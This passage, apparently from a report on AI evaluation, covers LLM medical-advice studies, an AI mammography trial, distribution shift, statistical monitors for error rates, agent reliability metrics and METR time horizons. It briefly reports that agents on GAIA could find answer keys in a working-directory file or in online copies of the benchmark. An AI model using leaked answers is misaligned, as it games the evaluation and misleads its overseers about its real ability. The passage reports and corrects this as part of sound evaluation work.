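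Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used their normal sources, mostly search engines or trusted websites. They collected 600 answers from each group.

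| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was significantly better than the people who used models at naming a relevant condition, and about as good at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users also left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

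Testing with exam questions or simulated patients would not have predicted this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

The models in the study are old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. OpenAI told The New York Times that it had phased out the model in the study and that its current ones were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Follow-up questions should reduce the first loss but may do less for the second. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users will benefit. The study's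 percentages should not be applied to today's chatbots, but it is still a good reason to test them with people.

The participants were also not ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients know their symptoms better than someone reading a script, but they may be frightened or in pain, so the error could go in either direction. Finally, participants used the models through a research interface. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) warns that instructions, tools and safeguards may differ between a model's programming interface, ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, even for the same model version, so results from testing one may not hold for the others.

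Trained users can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. The cases differed from those in the Oxford study, so training may not fully explain the difference in results. Experts can also be misled by AI errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

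Early results with real patients can be encouraging but inconclusive. A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients, and the physicians watching never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off than they would have been with an ordinary history.

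### A field trial with a good result

Sweden has tested AI in mammography with a comparison group and in normal use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and helped them look for cancers.

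The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12 per cent reduction could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The study was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it narrowly did.

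Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers, which makes it less likely that the whole increase came from finding tumours that would never have caused harm. The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

This is much stronger evidence of validity than a high AUROC on stored scans, because it compares software and radiologists together with the care women would otherwise have received. Interval cancers are also found whether or not the AI flagged the scan, which avoids much of the problem with sepsis labels. However, the trial recruited women in 2021 and 2022, and its baseline was two radiologists per scan. A clinic that normally uses one radiologist, or has a newer version of the software, still has to check its own results.

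## Detecting that conditions have changed

A clinic that validates its screening software on last year's patients learns how well the software worked last year. It then has to notice when that result no longer applies. This is hard because conditions change constantly and most changes do no harm.

### Kinds of shift

Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, if the retailer starts selling furniture, the refund assistant receives more requests about scratched tables. In label shift, some correct answers become more or less common, but the cases with each answer look the same as before. For example, more patients have flu in winter, but their symptoms are the same as in summer. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, once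 fake photographs of damage become common, reviewers may refuse a refund request supported by a photograph they would previously have accepted.

Different kinds of change often happen together. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common, and its symptoms may also change as it mutates or as people receive partly effective vaccines (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*).

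A change in the mix of cases can lower a system's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a program correctly reads 95 per cent of scans from a hospital's old scanner and 80 per cent of scans from a new one. If 80 per cent of scans come from the old scanner, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 per cent. If each scanner later produces half the scans, overall accuracy falls to 87.5 per cent.

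A change in the mix can also hide a decline. Suppose accuracy drops by 2 points on each scanner, to 93 and 78 per cent, while the old scanner's share of the work rises to 95 per cent. Overall accuracy then rises from 92 to 92.25 per cent. Recalculating it with the original 80/20 mix gives 90 per cent, which reveals the decline.

### Comparing inputs

Operators without reference labels often compare recent inputs with inputs from the baseline period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the value of an order. For every amount, it compares the share of orders at or below that amount in the two periods, then takes the largest difference. If 50 per cent of orders were for $60 or less in the baseline period and 42 per cent are now, the largest difference is at least 8 percentage points. For text and photographs, software turns each request into a list of numbers.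 A test such as maximum mean discrepancy then checks whether requests from different periods resemble each other less than requests from the same period do.

With plenty of data, these tests detect differences that are too small to matter. If the retailer compares two weeks of 20,000 requests each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 per cent level detects a change when the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.4 percentage points. A sale on garden chairs could easily cause a difference of that size.

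Even a large change may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an example with two easily distinguished classes, in which the share of one class falls from 70 to 30 per cent. The best rule for the old mix would still work well on the new one, and its error rate would rise from about 2 to 3 per cent. In another of their simulations, the classes overlap more, and a change in one class's share from 25 to 75 per cent raises the error rate from about 13 to 26 per cent. With enough data, a test for changes in the inputs would raise an alarm in both cases.

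How striking a change looks to people is a poor guide to how much it will harm a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images they had blurred, covered with a zigzag line or shifted to one side. Shifting is arguably the mildest of these changes to the human eye, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10 percentage points they had chosen to tolerate.

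Input tests also miss harmful changes. If fake photographs look like the real ones, the tests cannot detect them. An increase in rare but dangerous cases hardly affects the comparison either. If reports of injuries and dangerous products doubled from 50 to 100 a week, they would still be only 0.5 per cent of requests.

Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for a shift first and testing performance only if there is one. This saves labels, but if the first test looks only at inputs and only the correct answers have changed, the operator would never test performance. The operator should therefore keep taking the regular random sample recommended earlier and use input tests only to decide where to label more.

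### What no method can do without labels

Suppose the retailer has a full record of one week's requests and decisions but no labels. All the photographs may be genuine, with 4 per cent of decisions wrong. Or another 10 per cent of decisions may rely on fake photographs, so that 14 per cent are wrong. If the record looks the same either way, any method that uses only this record and the old labelled cases will give the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of the two situations.

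Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that, without assumptions about a system, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together are enough to establish the correct answers for those inputs. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new data.

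The proof extends earlier impossibility results about learning. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give an example with points spaced very closely along a line. The old data are every second point, all with the correct answer 0, and the new data are the points in between, all with the correct answer 1. The two sets of inputs are almost the same by the usual measure, and no input's correct answer changes, so this counts as covariate shift. Yet among rules that split the line at one point, the one that best fits the old data gets nearly all the new cases wrong.

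Additional assumptions can restore a guarantee. One is covariate shift with overlap, where overlap means that every kind of input in the new data also appeared in the old. The operator can then reweight the old results to match the new inputs. The hospital could use this method to predict an accuracy of 87.5 per cent for equal use of both scanners without labelling any new scans, as long as the program still performed as well on each scanner as before. The other assumption is label shift, under which the operator can infer from the new inputs how common each correct answer has become and reweight the old results to match.

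The operator has to know which assumption is true, because the same data can give different error rates. In the earlier example, an alert flags 170 of 1,000 patients, 80 of them correctly, and misses 20 who are ill, so it is wrong for 110 patients, or 11 per cent. Later it flags 310 of 1,000. If flagged and unflagged patients are each as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift), the alert is now wrong for 18 per cent of patients. If instead more patients are ill but the alert still catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest (label shift), then 30 per cent of patients are ill and the alert is wrong for 13 per cent. The operator cannot tell from the number of flags which shift has occurred. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that different sources of shift can occur together, and that an estimate which allows for only one of them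 may be inaccurate.

Overlap is also hard to establish when inputs are free text, since customers rarely write exactly the same message. The retailer would have to sort requests into groups and assume that accuracy within each group stays constant. Collecting more data may not be enough, because Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed for learning grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

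Methods without labels can still work well in practice. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. The share of new cases below that threshold is then their estimate of the new error rate. In their experiments, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But they acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts. Fake photographs would probably be one of these, because if the assistant were as confident about them as about real ones, the estimate would stay at 4 per cent even if the error rate had risen. Labelling a random sample of new cases gives an estimate that doesn't depend on assumptions about the shift.

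### Why repeated testing misleads

Suppose the retailer tests every week, at the 5 per cent level, whether the assistant's error rate has risen. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93 per cent. If the retailer tests 20 product categories separately, the chance is about 64 per cent in a single week.

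Adding each week's data to the earlier data doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an operator who keeps recalculating an ordinary lower confidence bound as data arrive. The bound was supposed to have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and it did when the operator calculated it only once. When the operator kept recalculating it, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10 per cent.

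The retailer could test at about the 0.1 per cent level each week, which would keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent for the year. But each test would then be much less likely to detect a real decline, and the retailer would have to decide in advance how many tests to run. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections gave looser bounds than methods designed for continuous use.

### Monitoring the error rate

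Podkopaev and Ramdas's own method looks only for a harmful rise in errors and allows the operator to check as often as it likes. It requires labels for at least some cases, though these may arrive late. It has three parts:

- an upper bound on the baseline error rate;
- a lower bound on the running error rate, which is the average since monitoring began;
- a tolerance, which is the increase that the operator is willing to accept.

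The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

For the refund assistant, the baseline is 4 per cent of 2,000 decisions. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any error measure with a fixed range, gives an upper bound that has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being too low. It adds

√(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.030,

or 3.0 points, so the upper bound is 7 per cent. With a tolerance of 2 points, the lower bound on the running error rate must pass 9 per cent to cause an alarm.

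The lower bound may also have a 2.5 per cent chance of ever failing while the monitor runs. Suppose the running error rate never exceeds the true baseline by more than 2 points. As long as both bounds hold, the lower bound is at most the running error rate, which is at most the true baseline plus 2 points, which is at most 9 per cent, so there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, and the chance of that is at most 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs and whatever kind of shift occurs. The checked cases must be independent and representative, so the retailer should choose them at random.

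*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a game of chance to test whether an error rate stays within a limit. Suppose the limit is 6 per cent, and a gambler starts with $1. Each checked decision multiplies the gambler's money by 1.94 if it is wrong and by 0.94 if it is right. At an error rate of exactly 6 per cent the game is fair, because 0.06 × 1.94 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 1, and at a lower rate it is unfavourable. In either case, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. If the gambler reaches $20, the retailer can therefore conclude that the error rate has exceeded 6 per cent, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm however long monitoring continues.

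If the error rate is constant, the gambler can play the same game against every possible limit, and the lowest limit not yet ruled out is a lower bound on the error rate. For a 2.5 per cent chance of failure, the gambler has to reach $40 to rule out a limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound when the error rate drifts.

Small increases take much longer to detect than large ones. If the gambler always made the best possible bets, showing that the rate exceeded a 6 per cent limit would take roughly 120 checked decisions when the true rate was 12 per cent, and roughly 930 when it was 8 per cent. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that the expected delay varies inversely with the size of the increase.

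### Choosing the baseline and the limit

A larger baseline lowers the level that the lower bound has to pass:

| Decisions checked at release | Points added by Hoeffding's inequality | Alarm when the lower bound passes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 | 12.1% |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 9.0% |
| 8,000 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 32,000 | 0.8 | 6.8% |

Four times as many checks halve the added margin. At six minutes a check, going from 2,000 to 8,000 would take another 600 hours.

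An exact binomial calculation gives most of this benefit without any more checks. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the greatest possible variability, which for yes-or-no errors means a rate near 50 per cent, but the assistant's errors are much rarer. The exact calculation uses this fact and puts the upper bound at about 5 per cent, which lowers the alarm level to about 7 per cent. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that bounds which adapt to the variance allow earlier alarms.

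The retailer may not need a baseline, because its claim is that no more than 6 per cent of decisions are wrong. A monitor set to 9 per cent would probably never raise an alarm at an error rate of 8 per cent, even though the claim would be false. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, which would suit this claim better than a comparison with the baseline. The comparison is more useful when the operator has made no promise about the error rate and wants to know whether the system has become worse.

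### How a running average delays detection

Suppose the assistant works well for a year, with 4 per cent errors, and then jumps to 14 per cent. The average error rate since the start reaches 9 per cent only after another full year, when the bad period has lasted as long as the good one. The lower bound passes 9 per cent even later. A monitor that started on the day of the jump might need only about 280 checked decisions, or a little over a week at 1,000 a month.

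The retailer doesn't know when the jump will come, but it can start a new monitor every week and act on the first alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this method, which has a weaker guarantee that covers only the average time to a false alarm. If each monitor has a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, that average is at least 1/0.05 = 20 weeks. The retailer can raise this minimum to 100 weeks by allowing each monitor only a 1 per cent chance, but it will then detect the jump more slowly.

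Timans and colleagues avoid the running average by testing whether the current error rate exceeds the limit. Some delay remains, because a gambler who keeps making the same bets through a long good period loses most of their money and has to win it back after the error rate jumps. The bets should therefore be small while there is little sign of trouble.

However, a monitor should not update its baseline as new data arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas examined a method that looks for any change in conditions. It missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because nothing changed after that. Even when such a method detects a shift, the evidence can later weaken as the shifted data become the "new normal".

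### How quickly the alarms went off

Zhang and colleagues combined this kind of monitor with the prediction-powered estimate described earlier, which corrects a model's labels with a few human ones. At each time step, the monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without. In one experiment, they added increasing noise to the images a classifier had to recognise. In another, they gradually exposed a small language model to questions that were too hard for it.

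| Experiment | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with predicted labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with growing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model with harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The predicted labels shortened the delay by 20 per cent for the images and 12 per cent for the language model. Better predictions shortened it more: with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm in the second experiment came at about step 450, which cut the delay by about a third. A poor judge can slow detection, because adding its labels widens the range of possible estimates and the bound has to allow for that. The guarantee against false alarms holds regardless of the judge's quality.

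All these alarms came long after the error rate had passed the limit, even though Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm. An operator who allows only 5 per cent should expect to wait longer.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built a monitor for models that keep adjusting themselves to new inputs. It uses the model's own uncertainty and needs no labels after release. Suppose that at release the model was uncertain but right in 3 per cent of cases, and that it is now uncertain in 25 per cent. If it is still uncertain but right in no more than 3 per cent, it must be wrong in at least 25 − 3 = 22 per cent. The actual assumption is slightly weaker, because the share of cases in which the model is uncertain but right can rise by as much as the share in which it is confident but wrong.

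When Schirmer and colleagues added severe noise to photographs from the start, the alarm went off in fewer than 25 steps with every adjustment method in their main comparison. It did not go off for unchanged photographs or for satellite images where errors increased but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had adjusted itself so badly that it gave the same answer for every image.

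These are good results, but the limit on methods without labels still applies. If the model becomes less confident but its answers remain correct, the monitor may raise a false alarm. If the model is confidently wrong, as it might be about fake photographs, the assumption holds but the monitor raises no alarm. Schirmer and colleagues found that the assumption held in nearly all their tests, though they acknowledge that checking it requires labels. The main exception was a model that did not adjust itself and was tested under severe noise. When Zhang and colleagues tried this approach on their images, where the noise was milder and grew gradually, it raised no alarm during the experiment.

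### Weighing false alarms against delay

An operator can get earlier alarms by accepting more false ones. For a shift present from the start, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the delay is approximately proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the chance that the lower bound fails. Their experiments set δ at 20 per cent. Lowering it to 2.5 per cent, as in the refund example, would make the delay about 2.3 times as long.

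The right balance depends on what an alarm leads to. If the assistant's error rate jumps from 4 to 14 per cent, each week of delay means 2,000 more wrong decisions. If an alarm only leads reviewers to check another 500 decisions, a false alarm takes 50 hours of work, and the retailer should accept several a year. If an alarm takes the assistant out of service, staff have to decide 20,000 requests a week themselves, so a false alarm is far more disruptive. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee against false alarms where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm.

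The retailer could therefore run two monitors on the same labelled decisions, a sensitive one that prompts more checks and a strict one that prompts a decision about suspending the assistant. The absence of an alarm from either monitor would not prove that the assistant is still performing well, because both guarantees limit false alarms but do not ensure that a decline will be detected by any particular date.

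## Measuring reliability over repeated use

An error rate is an average over many different requests, so it does not show whether a system would handle the same request equally well a second time. Suppose two AI agents both succeed 90 per cent of the time. Agent A has a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any task. Agent B always succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each agent attempts one randomly chosen task eight times, A has a 43 per cent chance (0.9^8) of succeeding every time, while B has a 90 per cent chance, because it succeeds every time if the task is one it can solve.

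The two agents perform differently only when the same task is repeated. On eight different random tasks, each agent has a 43 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure.

A can be the better choice when software can tell that an attempt has failed, because A can try again and reach 99 per cent, while B will keep failing on the same tasks. If nobody can tell, B is easier to manage, because staff can learn which tasks it fails and take those over. A refund assistant like A could also treat two customers with identical broken lamps differently for no reason.

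### Scoring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure this property with a score called outcome consistency. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, calculate (2p − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Agent B scores 1, because p is either 1 or 0 on every task.

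Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the first version of the formula gave 0 to any task whose runs did not all agree. Consistency figures from the early preprint are therefore not comparable with later ones. The corrected score is still too high when there are few runs, because they can agree by chance. With five runs per task, agent A would score about 0.71 on average.

Outcome consistency and accuracy together give the chance that an agent succeeds twice running on a random task:

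accuracy − (1 − consistency) / 4.

For A this is 0.9 − 0.36/4 = 0.81, and for B it is 0.9.

The retailer can't get these figures from its ordinary logs, since each request arrives only once. But it could rerun 200 recent requests five times each with payments disconnected. Reviewers would need to determine the right decision only once per request. At six minutes each, that would take 20 hours, and software could then check all 1,000 of the assistant's decisions against the reviewers' answers. The share of requests that the assistant gets right all five times is worth reporting alongside the average.

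### The twelve metrics

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues spread over their four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Metrics | Dimension score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; kinds of action taken; order of actions; cost and time | Average of outcome, actions and resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change and when instructions are reworded | Average of three ratios to normal accuracy, each capped at 1 |
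| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Brier score alone |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken constraint; severity of the breaches | 1 − probability of a breach × average severity |

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 72 per cent when users reword their instructions has a robustness of 0.9 on that metric. The score for resources is e^−c, where c is the average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If the cost of repeating a task typically has a standard deviation of half its mean, the score is e^−0.5, or about 0.61.

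The Brier score compares the agent's stated confidence c with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². If the agent is 90 per cent confident, (c − y)² is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

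### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and handles refunds, cancellations and booking changes for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

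The protocol runs each task five times. It also rewords the instructions in five ways, makes tools fail with 20 per cent probability, and changes data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100, and an AI judge checks whether it broke any constraints.

Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The figures for three of the models on τ-bench come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterparts for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku:

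| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Agents coped with broken tools better than with reworded instructions. On GAIA, all but one kept at least 95 per cent of their accuracy when tools failed, but some lost up to a third of it when instructions were reworded, according to Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem.

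Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their success rate. But their confidence scores did not reliably get better at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones, and on GAIA some models' scores got worse at this. An operator who wants to send doubtful cases to staff needs scores that make this distinction. Newer models also violated constraints much less often, but wrong charges or refunds were still the most common violation.

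### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in capability, though that conclusion depends a good deal on the metrics used.

On GAIA, the weakest agent had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as three agents with much higher accuracy. It mostly failed every time, with an accuracy of 12.9 per cent, while the others mostly succeeded every time, with accuracies of 68.5, 73.3 and 79.2 per cent.

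Measuring the chance of repeated success leads to a different conclusion. For the three models on τ-bench, the formula above, allowing for the small number of runs, gives a chance of succeeding twice in a row of about one in eight for Claude 3 Haiku, just over half for GPT-5.2 and nearly three quarters for GPT-5.5. That is a large improvement for someone who needs the job done correctly every time. It is partly a difference between a small model and two large ones, but GPT-5.5 also clearly beats GPT-5.2.

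Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but the predictability score partly depends on it. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Predictability accounts for more than four fifths of the rise in overall reliability from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's predictability score of 0.844 is hardly better than the 0.837 it would have scored by stating a confidence of 79.5 per cent every time. Its confidence seems to reflect how often it succeeds on average, but is a much weaker guide to when it will succeed.

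The comparison also depends on the scale used. Robustness starts close to its maximum, so the overall score has little room to rise. GPT-5.5's failure rate is 74 per cent lower than Claude 3 Haiku's, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 62 per cent lower. Reliability still lags when measured this way, but not by much.

Rabanser and colleagues also found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench but almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. One GAIA agent with an accuracy of 25.7 per cent had the same overall reliability (0.82) as another with 76.2 per cent, so the overall score is a poor basis for choosing between agents. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, so two tasks could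 account for the whole difference in outcome consistency between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5.

Faulty benchmarks can distort measurements of reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and predictability rose for almost all agents once the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. On GAIA, the team found that agents could find the correct answers in a file left in their working directory or in online copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to both before the final version.

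Nobody has yet published these metrics for the models of autumn 2026, which are considerably stronger. Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept it for a perfect model but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that benchmarks keep getting harder. At 99 per cent accuracy, outcome consistency can't fall below 0.96, but at 80 per cent it could be anything from 0.36 to 1. An operator therefore can't judge from accuracy alone how repeatable a system is if it still fails fairly often.

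### Failures per mile or per tool call

The classical definition of reliability requires a stated period and stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use it because, for agents in general, nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which demands an agent will face or what conditions it will run in. The definition is easier to apply to a particular deployed system. The retailer's claim, for example, already defines a wrong decision, the requests it covers and the operating conditions.

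Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that established reliability methods apply to AI systems once engineers reinterpret their terms. Exposure may be measured in tool calls or hours of work instead of hours of operation, and a repair may mean retraining a model or tightening a permission. They count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the result is right, and they also count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. Passing a case to a human because the evidence is insufficient counts as a success, which is sensible as long as the operator also reports how often this happens. The rule about reasoning is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model can produce a fluent explanation after it has already reached its answer.

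One of their case studies uses the Californian disengagement reports discussed earlier, for four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They assume that the expected number of disengagements in month t is

miles driven × e^(α + βt),

where α sets the starting rate and β is its trend. If β is negative, the rate per mile is falling, which engineers call reliability growth. Each month multiplies the rate by e^β.

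| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles. Pony AI had the fewest disengagements, but its rate was nearly three times Waymo's.

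The intervals allow for clustering. A simple model of random events (the Poisson model) assumes that the variance of monthly counts roughly equals their average. Pan and colleagues found that the variance was twice the average for Waymo and three times the average for Pony AI, perhaps because routes or fleets changed. They multiplied the standard errors by the square root of this ratio, which raised Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. With the larger error, Waymo's improvement (β = −0.021) was no longer borderline, and chance could easily explain it. They conclude that Cruise and Pony AI improved per mile and that Waymo's managers should have kept monitoring before reporting progress.

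This analysis is careful, but its data are counts of drivers taking over. Cruise's takeover rate fell by 7 per cent a month, or 58 per cent over a year. Some of that fall could have come from drivers learning to trust the car, or from easier routes.

The retailer could use the same method to check whether a repair worked. Suppose order lookups failed 120 times in 60,000 calls before a fix and 60 times in 50,000 calls after it. The rate fell from 2 to 1.2 per 1,000 calls, a ratio of 0.6. If the failures were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio would be 0.44 to 0.82, which is good evidence of an improvement. If they clustered as much as Pony AI's disengagements, the interval would be 0.35 to 1.03, which includes 1, so the fix might have done nothing. A single database outage can easily cause 40 of the failures, so the log should record which ones share a cause. A repair can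 also introduce new kinds of failure, which a count of the original kind would not include.

Pan and colleagues complain that public collections of AI incidents record what went wrong but not how much the systems were used. Engineers can use these collections to list possible failures, but not to calculate failure rates. Pan and colleagues had to illustrate their methods with cars and laboratory tests because no public record of deployed agents includes the necessary usage data.

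### Why agents fail together

Suppose the retailer adds a second assistant to check the first, and each is wrong in 4 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16 per cent of cases, or 32 of the week's 20,000 decisions. But two agents built on the same model tend to err on the same cases, much as AI judges do. With a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, both would be wrong in about 2.8 per cent of cases, or roughly 570 a week, so most of the expected protection would be lost.

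Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents with the same model failed together to a large extent, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. Multiplying can also underestimate reliability. If five agents each complete their step 98 per cent of the time and the job needs all five, multiplying gives a success rate of about 90 per cent. But if they all fail on the same cases, the job succeeds 98 per cent of the time. Shared weaknesses therefore do the most damage when one agent is supposed to catch another's errors. A checker helps more if it uses new information, such as the bank's own record of the payment, than if it rereads the same photographs.

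### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model succeeds only half the time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as the human time increases. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. This length is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

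*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

Half of all attempts still fail at that length, which few operators would accept. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

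1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is how steeply success falls with length (unrelated to the β for disengagements). Solving for t gives the longest task that the model completes with probability p:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives this formula and explains that METR estimates h and β separately for each model. With two illustrative values of β, a 27-hour horizon shrinks as follows:

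| Required success rate | Task length if β = 1 | Task length if β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.8 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 2 minutes |

The last row deserves little trust because it depends on the exact shape of the curve where failures are rare, and a few badly written tasks could change it completely.

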